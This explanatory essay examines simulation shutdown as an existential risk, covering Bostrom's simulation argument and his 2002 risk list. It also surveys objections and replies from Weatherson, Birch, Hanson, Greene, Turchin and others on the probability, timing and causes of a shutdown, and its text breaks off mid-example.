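# Simulation shutdown as an existential risk: Bostrom's 2002 entry and the debate since

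## The entry in Bostrom's 2002 list and the argument behind it

Simulation shutdown is a hypothetical way for humanity to end. Our world would be a computer simulation run by a more advanced civilization, and it would stop either because the people running it (the simulators) switched it off or because something failed on their side. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, brought the idea into the study of human extinction by including it in a list of possible sudden ends of the world.

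That list appears in Bostrom (2002), *Existential Risks*, an early attempt to treat such disasters as a single subject. Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He reserves the term existential risk for the most widespread and severe, where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divides these into four classes. A Bang is the relatively sudden extinction of intelligent life, through an accident or a deliberate act of destruction. In a Crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, Bostrom's word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater capacities than ours. In a Shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it realizes only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a Whimper, a posthuman civilization arises but drifts,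 gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have almost entirely disappeared.

### The entry

Bostrom lists eleven Bangs, counting a catch-all for "something unforeseen", and the third is "We're living in a simulation and it gets shut down". Nuclear holocaust and the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology rank above it. A badly programmed superintelligence and an engineered pathogen come next, and asteroids are tenth. Preston Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the most detailed study of the subject, cites the entry as Bostrom's third most probable cause of human extinction. The order does suggest that, but Bostrom said he had ranked the Bangs only roughly and meant the ranking more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim.

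The entry is two paragraphs long. In the first, Bostrom sketches an argument for taking the simulation hypothesis seriously and adds that, if the hypothesis is true, the simulation could stop at any time. He says the simulators might end it because of our actions or because of something outside our world. He gives no example of either cause, and he mentions only a decision to end the simulation, although a hardware failure on the simulators' side would be just as fatal to us.

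In the second paragraph, Bostrom defends including shutdown at all. He concedes that a "philosophical" hypothesis may look frivolous next to nuclear war, but argues that we should base such evaluations on reasons rather than untrained intuition. Until someone refutes the simulation argument, he says, it would be intellectually dishonest to leave shutdown out.

Later in the paper, Bostrom observes that the top risks in every class come from human activity. The significant exceptions he finds are simulation shutdown, the catch-all entries, asteroid or comet impacts, and hostile extraterrestrials. He qualifies the shutdown exception because, on some versions of the simulation hypothesis, our activities cause the shutdown.

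Bostrom never gives shutdown its own probability. He writes that it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%, but that figure covers all the risks together, and he offers no way of dividing it among them. He also sets a low standard for what counts as a risk. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time because, given what people then knew, there was some subjective probability of disaster. By that standard, shutdown stays on the list as long as we cannot rule it out.

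### The simulation argument

Bostrom had circulated the underlying argument since 2001 and published it in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003). It starts by assuming that a computer running a suitable program would have experiences. Bostrom needs only a modest version of this assumption. It is enough if copying the computational processes of a human brain in fine detail, say at the level of individual synapses, would produce a mind, even if not everything that behaves like a person is conscious. Anyone who rejects this modest version can reject the argument.

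Bostrom next considers computing power. Estimates of what it takes to run a human brain range from about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He multiplies this by 100 billion people living fifty years each and gets roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations for the entire mental history of humankind. (The factors he lists give about ten times that, but the difference hardly matters because the argument has such a wide margin.) A computer with the mass of a large planet, built to designs that engineers can already describe, might perform 10⁴² operations per second. By his figures, it could simulate all of human history in about a millionth of a second. He calls this an ancestor simulation.

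Simulating the world outside people's heads adds little computation, because the simulators can take shortcuts. They can omit the inside of the Earth, represent distant stars in compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looks. If a simulated person notices a mistake, the simulators can edit her memory or rewind the simulation a few seconds.

The rest is counting. Let *p* be the fraction of civilizations at our level that survive to become posthuman. Let *q* be the fraction of posthuman civilizations that want to run ancestor simulations and have the means, and *N* the average number that each of these runs. If simulated histories contain as many people, on average, as unsimulated ones, then the fraction *F* of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

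F = pqN / (pqN + 1)

Suppose that 1% of civilizations become posthuman, that 1% of those run ancestor simulations, and that each of these runs a million, a small number for a civilization with planet-sized computers. Then *pqN* is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, so there are a hundred simulated histories for every original one, and *F* is 100/101, or about 99%. With the same *N*, *F* would fall below one half only if *pq* were less than one in a million.

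So at least one of three things must be true. Almost all civilizations like ours die out, or otherwise stall, before they become posthuman (*p* is near zero); almost no posthuman civilizations run ancestor simulations (*q* is near zero); or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation (*F* is near one). In 2011, Bostrom and Kulczycki reported a bug in the original derivation and proposed two repairs. According to Bostrom's website, *The Simulation Argument*, both repairs preserve the conclusion.

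Bostrom uses an indifference principle to move from a claim about almost everyone like us to a claim about us. If a fraction *x* of all observers like you live in simulations, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, your credence that you live in a simulation should be *x*. He compares this to carrying a junk DNA sequence that has no visible effects. If 60% of people carry the sequence and you have never been tested for it, you should be 60% confident that you carry it. He also points out that if nearly all people were simulated and everyone bet according to the principle, nearly everyone would win.

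Bostrom does not conclude that we live in a simulation, and the philosopher Teruji Thomas notes that his argument is strictly speaking not an argument for that hypothesis, though it suggests one. In 2003 Bostrom recommended spreading credence roughly evenly over the three alternatives, which gives the simulation hypothesis about a third. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, attributes to him a figure of around 20% from 2005. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom speaks of a "substantial probability" and prefers not to give a number.

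The risk of shutdown is the probability that we live in a simulation multiplied by the probability that it shuts down if we do. The argument bears only on the first factor, so it does not show that shutdown is likely. Suppose the probability that we are simulated is one third. If a simulation like ours has a one in a thousand chance of stopping this century, the risk for the century is one in three thousand, but if that chance is one half, the risk is one in six. The argument gives no reason to prefer either number. To choose between them, we would have to know what the simulators want and what resources they have. Bostrom addressed this only with a remark about the computing power needed to keep simulating a civilization that is becoming posthuman.

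Shutdown also differs from the extinction in the argument's first alternative, which would come from ordinary causes, such as a dangerous new technology, and would strike civilizations whether or not anyone was simulating them. A higher risk of early extinction somewhat lowers the risk of shutdown, because if nearly every civilization destroys itself early, few are left to run simulations, and we have less reason to think we live in one.

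### Has anyone refuted it?

Brian Weatherson replied within the year, in the same journal, with *Are You a Sim?* (Weatherson, 2003). He is willing to grant that simulated people will far outnumber everyone else, but he argues against the indifference principle. In his counterexample, a woman knows that over 90% of people like her are simulated, and has had an experience that is almost certainly unique among humans. Weatherson coins the word "suman" for anyone who is either a human with that experience or a simulated person without it. Hardly anybody has had the experience, so the sumans are very nearly the same people as the simulated, and also make up about 90% of the population. She does not know whether she is a suman, so applying the principle twice would make her about 90% sure that she is simulated and about 90% sure that she is a suman. But because she has had the experience, she can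 be a suman only if she is human, so the two credences are inconsistent.

The natural fix is to ban artificial properties like "suman". Weatherson argues that no purely formal rule can do this without also banning "simulated", because each can be defined in terms of the other. He then considers a more charitable reading, in which the principle applies only to the credences a person should have before taking her evidence into account. He thinks this version may well be true, but Bostrom would then also need the premise that nothing in our evidence bears on whether we are simulated. Weatherson sees no good reason to accept that premise. On some theories of evidence, a person who sees a dagger has different evidence from a simulated person whose experience feels exactly the same.

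In a 2004 blog post, *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, Weatherson described his paper as a refutation. Bostrom replies, in a summary on his website, that Weatherson misread the principle and left the arguments for it untouched. Their positions may be closer than this suggests, since Bostrom apparently agreed that the principle applies only before one considers evidence that distinguishes the two cases. They still disagree about what our evidence is. Weatherson argues only that a person may rationally stay confident that she is human even if most people like her are not, without claiming that she must. That is not enough to justify removing shutdown from a list of risks.

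Jonathan Birch's objection is more serious because it concerns where the premises come from. In *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism* (2012), he points out that Bostrom needs good scientific evidence about the physical limits of computation, since otherwise we have no reason to think that *N* is large. Bostrom also needs us to have no evidence about whether we are flesh and blood, since otherwise the indifference principle would not apply. Yet surely we know our own bodies at least as well as we know the capacities of planet-sized computers. Birch calls this combination of assumptions selective scepticism and finds no justification for it.

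Bostrom replies to this kind of objection by considering two cases. If we are not in a simulation, our evidence about computing is sound and the argument holds as before. If we are in one, the third alternative is true anyway. Birch had anticipated this reply. It works if the third alternative means "we live in a simulation", but the indifference principle requires it to mean "almost everyone like us lives in a simulation", and on that reading the reply fails. Our simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate one person, and might run very few simulations. So there is a fourth possibility, in which we are simulated but simulations are rare.

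Birch thinks this fourth possibility removes the constraint on our credence. He changes the DNA example so that only people who lack the sequence are reliably told how common it is, and asks why the reported 60% should still guide anyone. This step is weaker than it looks. Suppose you accept the indifference principle as a rule for prior credences, and then learn only that *if* you are not simulated, the simulated fraction is *x*. That information rules out only cases in which you are not simulated, so it cannot lower your credence in being simulated below *x*. There is still a doubt about the evidence, because we have never learned such a conditional. We have observations of physics, and how much we can infer from them about the simulators' computers depends on how often simulators give their creations misleading physics, which nobody knows.

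Greene replies to Birch that everyday objects, including hands, exist even if the world is a simulation, and that we would merely have learned something surprising about what they are made of. That seems right about hands, but it does not justify the inference about computers. If our hands are real and made of bits, then the limits of our computers are also real facts about our world, and we may learn little from them about the machine running the simulation.

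*Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza 2025) presents one of two new arguments that physicists published in 2025 against the idea that our universe is a simulation. It uses the link between information and energy to calculate what would be needed to simulate the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, or a low-resolution Earth just detailed enough to fit observations of high-energy neutrinos. Even the least demanding case requires energy or power that is either incompatible with physics or astronomically large. Vazza concludes that no universe with the same properties as ours could simulate it, though one with very different physics might.

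Bostrom replies that such critiques assume a comprehensive simulation, which he never proposed. This is a little unfair to the low-resolution case, but the main point stands. Bostrom's simulators can use most of their computing power on brains, and need only produce a plausible detector reading whenever a physicist checks, without computing the neutrinos themselves. Edge and Brown (2026) raise a similar complaint in their commentary on Vazza's paper. In a companion post, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they accept that a universe like ours cannot simulate another like it, but deny that this affects Bostrom's basic premise. Bostrom also mentions that the simulators' physics might allow far more powerful computers than ours does. He would do better not to rely on this, since it is open to Birch's objection that the estimate of *N* came from our physics and loses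 its basis if the simulators' physics is different.

The other argument comes from mathematical logic. Gödel proved that if a consistent set of axioms can be listed by a machine and is strong enough for arithmetic, it leaves some true statements unprovable. In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) use this and related theorems to argue that no purely algorithmic theory can capture all of physical reality. They reason that any simulation is an algorithm, so the universe is not a simulation. In *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, Khan (2026) welcomed the work as important.

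The blog post *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation* gives what looks like the decisive reply, that limits on deciding questions are not limits on running programs. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever halt, but a computer can still run any of those programs one step at a time. A simulator has to compute the world's next state, not prove theorems about it. The undecidability argument would work if the next state were uncomputable, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On whether we're living in a simulation*, thinks that what we know of physics suggests it is computable. An ancestor simulation also has to reproduce only human experience and can leave out most of the universe. Undecidability would matter there only if it showed up in brains, and the argument would then be an objection to Bostrom's assumption about consciousness.

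No one has yet produced the refutation that Bostrom asked for in 2002. Weatherson and Birch give good reasons to doubt that counting minds settles what we should believe, and a reader persuaded by them could reasonably give the simulation hypothesis a probability well below a third. That would reduce the risk of shutdown proportionally, but not to zero.

### Would shutdown count as an existential catastrophe?

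Shutdown also may not belong on the list by Bostrom's own definition. In 2002 he remarked that this scenario was perhaps conceptually more complicated than most of the others, but he did not elaborate. An existential catastrophe has to destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or ruin its potential. If our simulators are the descendants of people on an original Earth, then they are Earth-originating intelligent life, and they will still exist after they switch us off. On that reading, shutdown belongs in the same category of the 2002 grid as genocide, which Bostrom classed as terminal for its victims but local in scope.

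In a footnote, Greene responds to a version of this worry from a referee, who suggested that shutdown might be much less bad than the destruction of an unsimulated world, since sentient life would continue elsewhere. If many similar simulations are running in parallel, so would people very like us. Greene answers that many cosmologists believe the same of an unsimulated world. They think the observable universe probably contains other sentient life, and that the universe as a whole is probably infinite, in which case it contains many beings just like us. So anyone who finds shutdown tolerable on these grounds should also find ordinary human extinction tolerable.

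That removes the consolation that someone survives somewhere. It does not quite settle whether a shutdown meets the definition, because the simulators, unlike aliens in another galaxy, might originate from Earth. The simplest fix is to let "Earth" mean the planet we live on, simulated or not. A shutdown would then end everything that began here, which fits Bostrom's explanation that an existential risk imperils humankind as a whole.

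The clause about potential is harder to satisfy. Greene mentions, without rebutting it, the idea that destruction at the basement level (the world that no one is simulating) is worse because it wastes an astronomical number of future lives. If our simulators were never going to let us grow into a posthuman civilization, a shutdown would destroy much less potential than their own extinction would. Bostrom now adds that simulators could end a simulated civilization without ending the individuals in it, whom they might keep running elsewhere. Such a shutdown would end our history, but it would not be a Bang, because the people would still be alive.

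## Hanson's advice on how to live, and shutdowns we could not prevent

How long a simulation lasts depends partly on what its makers want from it. Bostrom did not guess what that might be in his 2002 entry, but the economist Robin Hanson had done so a year earlier. After reading a draft of Bostrom's argument, Hanson asked in *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001) what people should do differently if they might be simulated. Much of his advice is about giving the simulators reasons to keep the simulation running.

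### Hanson's argument

Hanson starts from an ordinary rule for decisions under uncertainty. You do not know exactly which world you live in, so you should consider what an action would do in each world you might be in, and weight the results by that world's probability. Even a small chance that you are simulated should therefore slightly affect what you do. By "should" he means only what serves common human wants, such as a long life without pain, the same for other people, a good reputation and some influence.

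If every simulation faithfully reproduced all of human history, including the future, the possibility that we live in one would have little bearing on how we should live. But simulating everything in full detail takes a lot of computation. Engineers who simulate a vibrating aircraft wing compute most finely where the wing bends most, and Hanson expects simulators to save computation in similar ways. Varying the detail is harder when a real person takes part in the simulation, so he expects such simulations to have edges in space and time instead. Judging by why people make simulations now, he expects some to serve historical research, but thinks perhaps the vast majority would be entertainment.

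Hanson's main example is a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated so that one guest from the future can attend. The computer runs for one night and simulates only the people in the building and perhaps a few visible from it. If the guest goes for a walk in the city, the computer might erase the partygoers and simulate people in the street instead. A simulated partygoer who knew this and wanted to go on living would try to stop anyone from leaving and make sure everybody enjoyed themselves, in case the guest got bored and ended the simulation early. She would have little reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because she would not live to retire and the simulation does not include Ethiopia.

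Nobody knows which simulation, if any, they are in. Hanson claims that if the same changes in behavior make sense in most of the simulations we might be in, we can make those changes anyway.

Hanson draws two pieces of advice from the premise that simulations are limited. First, if few simulations run through all of history, the world is more likely to end soon, so you should live more for today and care less about the distant future, including your own. Second, simulators may use statistics, old recordings or very simple programs in place of people far from the center of interest. You presumably care less about these substitutes than about conscious people, so you should worry less about how your actions affect the rest of the world.

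Hanson's other advice depends on what the simulators like. If they want entertainment, you should be entertaining, by which he means dramatic in ways that any culture would recognize. If they like turning points in history, you should take part in pivotal events, and perhaps keep an interesting event going, because the simulation might stop soon after it ends. If they enter the simulation to play famous people, and leave when they are not having fun, you should keep the famous people around you happy and interested in you. If they prefer worlds that resemble their own past, our world should look likely to grow rich, as theirs did. If they enjoy playing a moral God, you should lead a life that they would praise.

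### Finney's objection

The programmer Hal Finney replied to a draft on a mailing list in March 2001. He counted 21 "if"s in it and complained that everything depended on the simulators' motives, which nobody knows. He thought that for almost every recommendation one could describe equally plausible simulators who would want the opposite. A world that grew rich in the usual way might bore simulators exploring alternative histories. Others might force history along a fixed path while they studied the social details, so our efforts to grow rich would make no difference. He also questioned the goal of a long run, since a simulated person might care more about many reruns, or about persuading the simulators to move her into their own world.

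Hanson replied the same day. He said that people raise similar objections to most discussions of the far future, such as those about interstellar colonization, and that we should do the best we can, concentrating on the predictions we are most confident about. That is a fair answer to someone who wants to drop the subject, but the same standard would rule out much of his own list. His guesses about motives assume simulators who resemble us, which is disputed. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019), Turchin, Batin and colleagues argue that our simulators are more likely to be aliens than our descendants. Such aliens might simulate many possible civilizations to learn why they see no others, and what people enjoy at parties would tell us little about their motives.

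The recommendations also conflict. Simulators who reward virtue would presumably disapprove of violence, which Hanson includes among the dramatic qualities, and might also disapprove of indifference to distant strangers. Living for today means spending, but a world needs people who save if it is going to grow rich. Hanson qualifies most of his advice with "all else equal", which removes the formal contradiction but gives no way to choose between spending and saving.

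One person would also have less influence over a larger simulation. A charming guest might prolong a simulated party. In a simulation of the whole Earth, her charm would matter only if the simulators were watching her, and her savings would barely affect whether the world looked likely to grow rich.

### Are simulated people's lives likely to be short?

The advice to live for today needs fewer assumptions about motives, but Finney objected to it too. He argued that if our descendants are simulating us, then human history lasted long enough for simulations to become common, so we should be more optimistic about living a long time. Hanson called this a good point, but he may have conceded too much, because the long history belongs to the simulators. It suggests that a species like ours can survive its own weapons, but not that anyone will keep our simulation running. Finney added that the world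 keeps getting more interesting, so the simulation is probably not about to stop. Hanson replied that this would reassure us only if the simulators cared about the world as a whole, since someone visiting a party would leave when it got dull.

A more serious problem is that most simulations could be small while most simulated people live in large ones. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, points out that even if tiny simulations were a million times as common as large ones, the large ones would hold about a thousand times as many people, because each contains billions. Bostrom had similarly calculated in 2003 that most simulated people would live in single-mind simulations only if these outnumbered ancestor simulations by about 100 billion to one.

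Chalmers was answering Schwitzgebel, who accepts the arithmetic in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* (2024) but thinks the resources needed for large simulations might outweigh it. People today run a great many small simulations and hardly any with billions of individually modeled inhabitants. Schwitzgebel concludes that if we are simulated, there is a substantial chance that our world is small or brief, and he offers 10%, 50% and 90% as possible figures. Chalmers replies that the million-to-one guess already takes those resources into account. He adds that a small simulation has to get its inhabitants' memories of the outside world from somewhere. If you remember a long video call with a friend in another city, something had to produce the friend's half of the conversation, and that may require a simulated friend. He still gives about a one in ten chance that our simulation is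 small, if we are in one.

The computing power a simulation needs may matter even less than Chalmers suggests. Bostrom estimates that nearly all of it goes into simulating brains, so one person's evening takes about as much computing at a simulated party as on a simulated Earth. A century with eight billion people would take about as much as roughly six trillion parties of fifty guests, because both contain about the same number of person-evenings. The question is how simulators divide their computing power between simulated parties and simulated Earths, and we can't answer it from how little a single party needs.

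This counts against Hanson's advice to care less about distant people, who probably exist if our simulation is large. It counts less against his advice to live for today, because even a simulation of the entire Earth might cover only a decade, and everyone in it would then have the same reason to spend their savings.

Schwitzgebel (2017), in *1% Skepticism*, estimates the weight of that reason using a choice between weeding his garden, which is unpleasant now but pays off later, and reading Borges, which is pleasant now. He values each at 3 units in total. He then allows a 1% chance that he is radically mistaken about his world, for instance because he is in a brief simulation. If he is mistaken, he supposes, the long-term benefits have only a 50% chance of arriving. This lowers the value of reading to 2.995 and of weeding to 2.980. He picks up the book, but a difference of 0.015 could decide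 only a choice that was already very nearly tied. The effect grows in proportion to the probability of being mistaken.

### Bostrom on conduct

Bostrom cited Hanson's paper in 2003 but thought the implications of being simulated were "not all that radical". He argued that ordinary empirical study of our world is the best guide to how the simulators have set it up, so we should go on making plans and predictions as before. He thought any changes to our beliefs should be slight, because we have little confidence in our understanding of posthuman motives. This is close to Finney's position, though Bostrom allows that we might one day learn more.

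He did suggest one way the possibility could affect behavior at every level. The simulators may be simulated too, and perhaps nobody can be sure of living at the unsimulated basement level. Everyone would then have to consider that simulators at a lower level might reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds. Even the basement civilization would have a selfish reason to behave well, which would give the civilizations above it more reason to do so, and so on up the hierarchy.

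The argument's weak step is its appeal to morality. The uncertainty gives everyone a reason to please possible simulators, but it produces ethical behavior only if the simulators reward ethics and not, say, drama. The evidence is not encouraging. Schwitzgebel argues that beings who could create our world could probably also have prevented much of its suffering, so if they exist they are probably cruel or indifferent. Chalmers also suspects that any creator would be morally imperfect, but he notes that this is the old problem of evil and that the traditional replies are about as convincing here as they are in defense of God.

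More recently, Bostrom has asked for more than business as usual. His 2024 draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", the beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be simulators, advanced aliens or gods. If they share norms, we have a prudential reason to respect those norms, because how the host treats us may depend on it. We also have a moral reason, like a visitor's reason to follow the rules of the house. His main practical conclusion is that any superintelligent AI we build should respect these norms too. The forum post *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea rests on assumptions about the motives of advanced AIs and aliens that need better grounding.

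An appendix to Bostrom's draft shows how hard it is to act on such norms. Delaying superintelligence may save the simulators computing power if they have set our world to run until a fixed calendar year, but it may use more if they have set our world to run until we build superintelligence. We cannot tell which case we are in.

### Shutdowns that do not depend on us

With a fixed end date, nothing we did would matter to the shutdown. Turchin and colleagues list ten reasons why a simulation might stop, in what they consider descending order of probability:

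1. It needs more computing power than the simulators have.
2. The simulators are studying the creation of advanced AI, and they stop shortly after it happens.
3. They are studying global catastrophes, so our world is likely to have one.
4. Glitches or viruses build up until the simulators have to reload it.
5. The inhabitants realize that they are simulated.
6. It completes the task for which the simulators built it.
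7. An accident, such as a power cut, stops the computer.
8. Our simulators are simulated too, and somebody shuts *them* down.
9. Everyone inside has died, or all natural processes have ended.
10. We cross some unknown threshold, such as settling the galaxy or causing too much suffering.

The order is the researchers' judgment, and they attach no probabilities to it. Our behavior could plausibly affect the demand for computing power, the inhabitants' awareness and the unknown threshold, but hardly a power cut or the fate of the simulators' own world. We also have little control over whether the task is completed, since we do not know what it is. If the simulators are studying catastrophes, avoiding one might not save us, because Turchin and colleagues expect them to switch us off whatever the result. They make an exception for simulators who want to resurrect the dead, who would move everyone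 into an afterlife before stopping.

Accidental shutdowns may be rarer than they sound, because simulated time can run faster than the simulators' time. If ours ran a thousand times faster, a power cut that happened once a year for the simulators would happen once in a thousand of our years. Turchin and colleagues add that the last milliseconds of computing after the power fails could feel like years to people inside a deeply nested simulation, with the stars perhaps disappearing first. That would require our time to run billions of times faster than time at the basement level.

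*Historical Simulations*, a paper summarized on Bostrom's website *The Simulation Argument*, gives an approximate date for a planned shutdown. It predicts that simulators will stop each simulation when its inhabitants are about to create simulations of their own. The paper puts that point at around 2050 and calls planning beyond it futile.

Turchin and colleagues also argue, without relying on any particular cause of shutdown, that the end is near. They adapt the Doomsday argument, which estimates how long something will last by assuming that we are observing it at a random moment. On that assumption, there is an even chance that we are in the second half of our simulation's run, with less time remaining than has already passed. If the simulation started in 1900, there is an even chance that it will stop by about 2150.

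That date depends almost entirely on when the simulation began. If it began with the Big Bang, the same reasoning gives it an even chance of lasting another 14 billion years. If it began yesterday and gave us false memories, it will probably end within days. Turchin and colleagues doubt that it began yesterday, because producing the memories would first have required simulating a life, but they admit that one set of memories could serve many short runs. They favor a recent start because they think simulators would be most interested in the roughly 150 years from about 1900 to the arrival of superintelligent AI. That guess about motives already implies an end around 2050, and the Doomsday argument adds little.

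The assumption that our moment is random is also doubtful. In 2003 Bostrom distinguished his own argument from the Doomsday argument. His indifference principle can apply to whether we are simulated, because we do not know that, but not to when we live, because we know that we live in the early twenty-first century. The philosopher Peter Lewis likewise concluded that the simulation argument succeeds and the Doomsday argument fails. Turchin and colleagues respond that Lewis did not consider the version based on duration or apply it inside a simulation. They are right about that, but they still have to explain why our moment should count as random. People could ask how long their simulation will last only after somebody had thought of simulations, and the period since then may be very untypical of the whole run.

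### Why a risk we cannot affect still matters

Schwitzgebel describes sitting in an airliner as it descends through fog and turbulence. He puts his chance of dying in a crash at about one in a million, and thinks he is at least ten times as likely to die that day because he is in a short simulation. He can't do anything about either risk, so he decides to sit tight.

That is sensible for the next few minutes, but a risk that nobody can reduce still affects which plans are worth making. If a simulation has a constant 0.1% chance of stopping each year, it will last about 1,000 more years on average. A benefit due in 1,000 years then has only a 37% chance of arriving, and one due in 10,000 years has less than one chance in 20,000. So the higher the risk of shutdown, the weaker the case for putting the distant future ahead of people alive now. (If the future would contain more misery than happiness,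 an early end would be less of a loss, or even a gain.)

We do not know that we are simulated, however, and this limits the effect. As an illustration, suppose that there is a one-third chance that we are, and that the yearly risk of shutdown is 0.1% if so. Leaving aside every other danger, the probability that our world still exists after *t* years is

S(t) = 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.999ᵗ

This is about 97% after a century and 79% after 1,000 years. It stays above two-thirds over any period, because a world that nobody is simulating cannot be shut down.

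The two cases should not be averaged into a single yearly risk of 0.033%. That would give a 72% chance of surviving 1,000 years and less than a 4% chance of surviving 10,000, when the correct figure for 10,000 years is still about 67%. Averaging fails because survival is evidence against being simulated. In this example, people still here after 1,000 years should lower their probability of being simulated from 33% to about 16%.

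The case for living for today can therefore be no stronger than the case for thinking that we are simulated. On these numbers, a plan for 2100 would keep two-thirds of its expected value even if every simulation stopped in 2050. Schwitzgebel puts the probability that we are simulated at 0.1% to 1%, so on his view shutdown could remove at most 1% of a plan's expected value.

Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, quotes Hanson's advice to live for today but uses it to argue for helping others soon. If many copies of you exist in short simulations, they all make the same choice you do, so when you help someone now, they do too. Work aimed at the distant future does good only for the copies whose worlds last that long. The argument holds only if the people you help are also simulated in some detail, so it applies to a simulated Earth but not to Hanson's simulated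 party.

The obvious reply is that we should act as if we were not simulated, because that is where our actions could matter most. Tomasik's own figures mostly support it. He estimates how much more good we can do by aiming at the far future than by helping now as

*TD* / *F*

Here *T* is how much more a given amount of experience in the far future matters, for example because it is more intense, and he sets it at 10⁴. *D* is a discount of 10⁻³ for the difficulty of influencing anything so remote. *F* is the share of all future computing, measured by the experience it produces, that is spent simulating planets at about our stage, and he guesses 10⁻⁶. The result is 10⁷, so aiming at the far future still comes out ten million times better. Without simulations, his assumptions would put the advantage at about 10³¹. He stresses that the inputs are guesses and that different ones could reverse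 the result.

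## Would running our own simulations get ours shut down?

Some causes of shutdown may be within our control. If we are simulated, the computers we build are simulated too, and a machine at the basement level does all their computing. If we simulate people who go on to simulate others, that machine has to run them as well. Our world would need more computing power as our technology improved, and the simulators might decide to stop running it.

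### The cost of a posthuman civilization

By Bostrom's estimates for a single brain, simulating eight billion people in real time takes roughly 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations per second. He noted in 2003 that simulating our machines might eventually take more computing power than simulating our brains. Turchin and colleagues put the Bitcoin network alone at about 10²³ operations per second in 2019, and they doubt that a simulator could easily approximate its work. The network's total is still less than the brains require. But if we built one planet-sized computer performing 10⁴² operations per second, and the simulators had to reproduce all its work, our simulation would need at least 10¹⁵ times as much computing power as it does now.

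The increase depends on the shortcuts that Bostrom expects simulators to take. A simulation that tracked every particle would need the same computing power whether the particles made up a rock or a computer. The computer needs more only if the simulators ignore the inside of the rock.

In a mailing-list post of 13 March 2001, Bostrom replied to Hanson's joke that anyone who wants rich descendants has a reason to hope for life in a simulation. He argued that simulators would probably often end simulations that became expensive, which he equated with their inhabitants becoming posthuman. In that case, only the second of his three alternatives leaves our descendants much of a future, because they die out before becoming posthuman under the first and the simulators stop them at about the same point under the third. He concluded that the best we could hope for was the second, in which practically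 all posthuman civilizations lose the desire to run ancestor simulations.

Bostrom is more cautious in his 2003 paper. He says only that simulating even one posthuman civilization might take a prohibitive amount of computing power, in which case we should expect shutdown when we are about to become posthuman. He still concludes that the second alternative would then be our best hope. In *Historical Simulations*, Jenkins (2006) based his forecast of a shutdown around 2050 on a related worry about "stacking", or simulations within simulations.

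Robert Bradbury, whose estimate for a planet-sized computer Bostrom used, suggested in the 2001 mailing-list discussion that simulators might want to watch this transition. They might study how often civilizations survive it, how the others fail, or what leads some to renounce a dangerous technology. With enough computing power, they could run many histories from beginning to end. Hanson granted this, but replied that the later part of a history takes vastly more computing power to simulate than the earlier part, so there should be many more simulations of people like us than of civilizations that run their own simulations. If simulators ran a million histories up to our stage and continued a thousand of them, each would have one chance in a thousand of continuing.

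Hanson's reply is strongest if the simulators have several interests and can satisfy some of them by simulating the early centuries. Simulators who cared only about the transition would get nothing from a history that ended before it, so they would have little reason to start a million histories and finish only a thousand.

### Why nested simulations are a special case

Greene concentrates on using computers to run ancestor simulations. He asks the reader to imagine using a computer to simulate themselves working on that same computer. The simulated computer would have to run the simulation too, as would the computer inside that one, and so on, so the program would never finish. He calls this the hanging problem.

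By Bostrom's figures, the demand for computing could grow quickly. Suppose every civilization runs a million ancestor simulations, each needing 10³⁶ operations. A planet-sized computer at the basement level could run the first million in one second. If the people in each of those ran a million of their own, the extra work would take about twelve days. One more generation of simulations would take about 32,000 years.

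Programmers today usually end a program that loops forever or exhausts a machine's resources, and Greene thinks simulators might do the same. Programming our own simulations to stop just before their inhabitants started simulations of their own would not make us safe, because it would be evidence that our simulators had programmed ours the same way. If we allowed a fixed number of levels of simulation, we would have to consider that we might be on the last one.

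Simulators could instead prevent nested simulations by altering the simulated world's physics so that the necessary computers fail, or its people so that nobody wants to build them. Greene objects that such changes would make the simulation useless for many kinds of research. He calls this the relevance problem. To find out what caused the First World War, historians would run a great many simulations with slightly different starting conditions and look for trends. Large changes to physics or psychology would spoil the data. Someone who only wanted to experience the war would need one or a few simulations and might not mind the changes. Greene assumes that we are at least as likely to be in a research simulation as in one made for entertainment, while Hanson expected entertainment to dominate. Both were extrapolating from what people use simulations for now.

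The simulators could also make a less drastic change, letting us build our computers and then feeding us invented results. Bostrom thought they would have to simulate computers down to the individual logic elements, because we can check what computers do. But we could check an ancestor simulation only by running another, and the simulators could make the two agree. If the invented results were plausible, our history would go on much as it would have with real ones. Ending the simulation may still be simpler, but the relevance problem does not require it.

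### Margaret's choice

To examine the decision to run simulations, Greene imagines a computer scientist, Margaret, who is writing a program that will simulate her own past life millions of times, varying the starting conditions and chance events. Each simulation takes a few seconds to run, but the Margaret inside it cannot tell her life from the original. To prevent endless nesting, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program. If she decides against it, she lives out a natural lifespan.

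Margaret finishes the program and wants to see the results, but she realizes she may be one of the simulated Margarets, in which case running it will kill her. Greene gives running the program a value of +1 if she is the original and −1 if she is simulated, and gives not running it a value of 0 in both cases.

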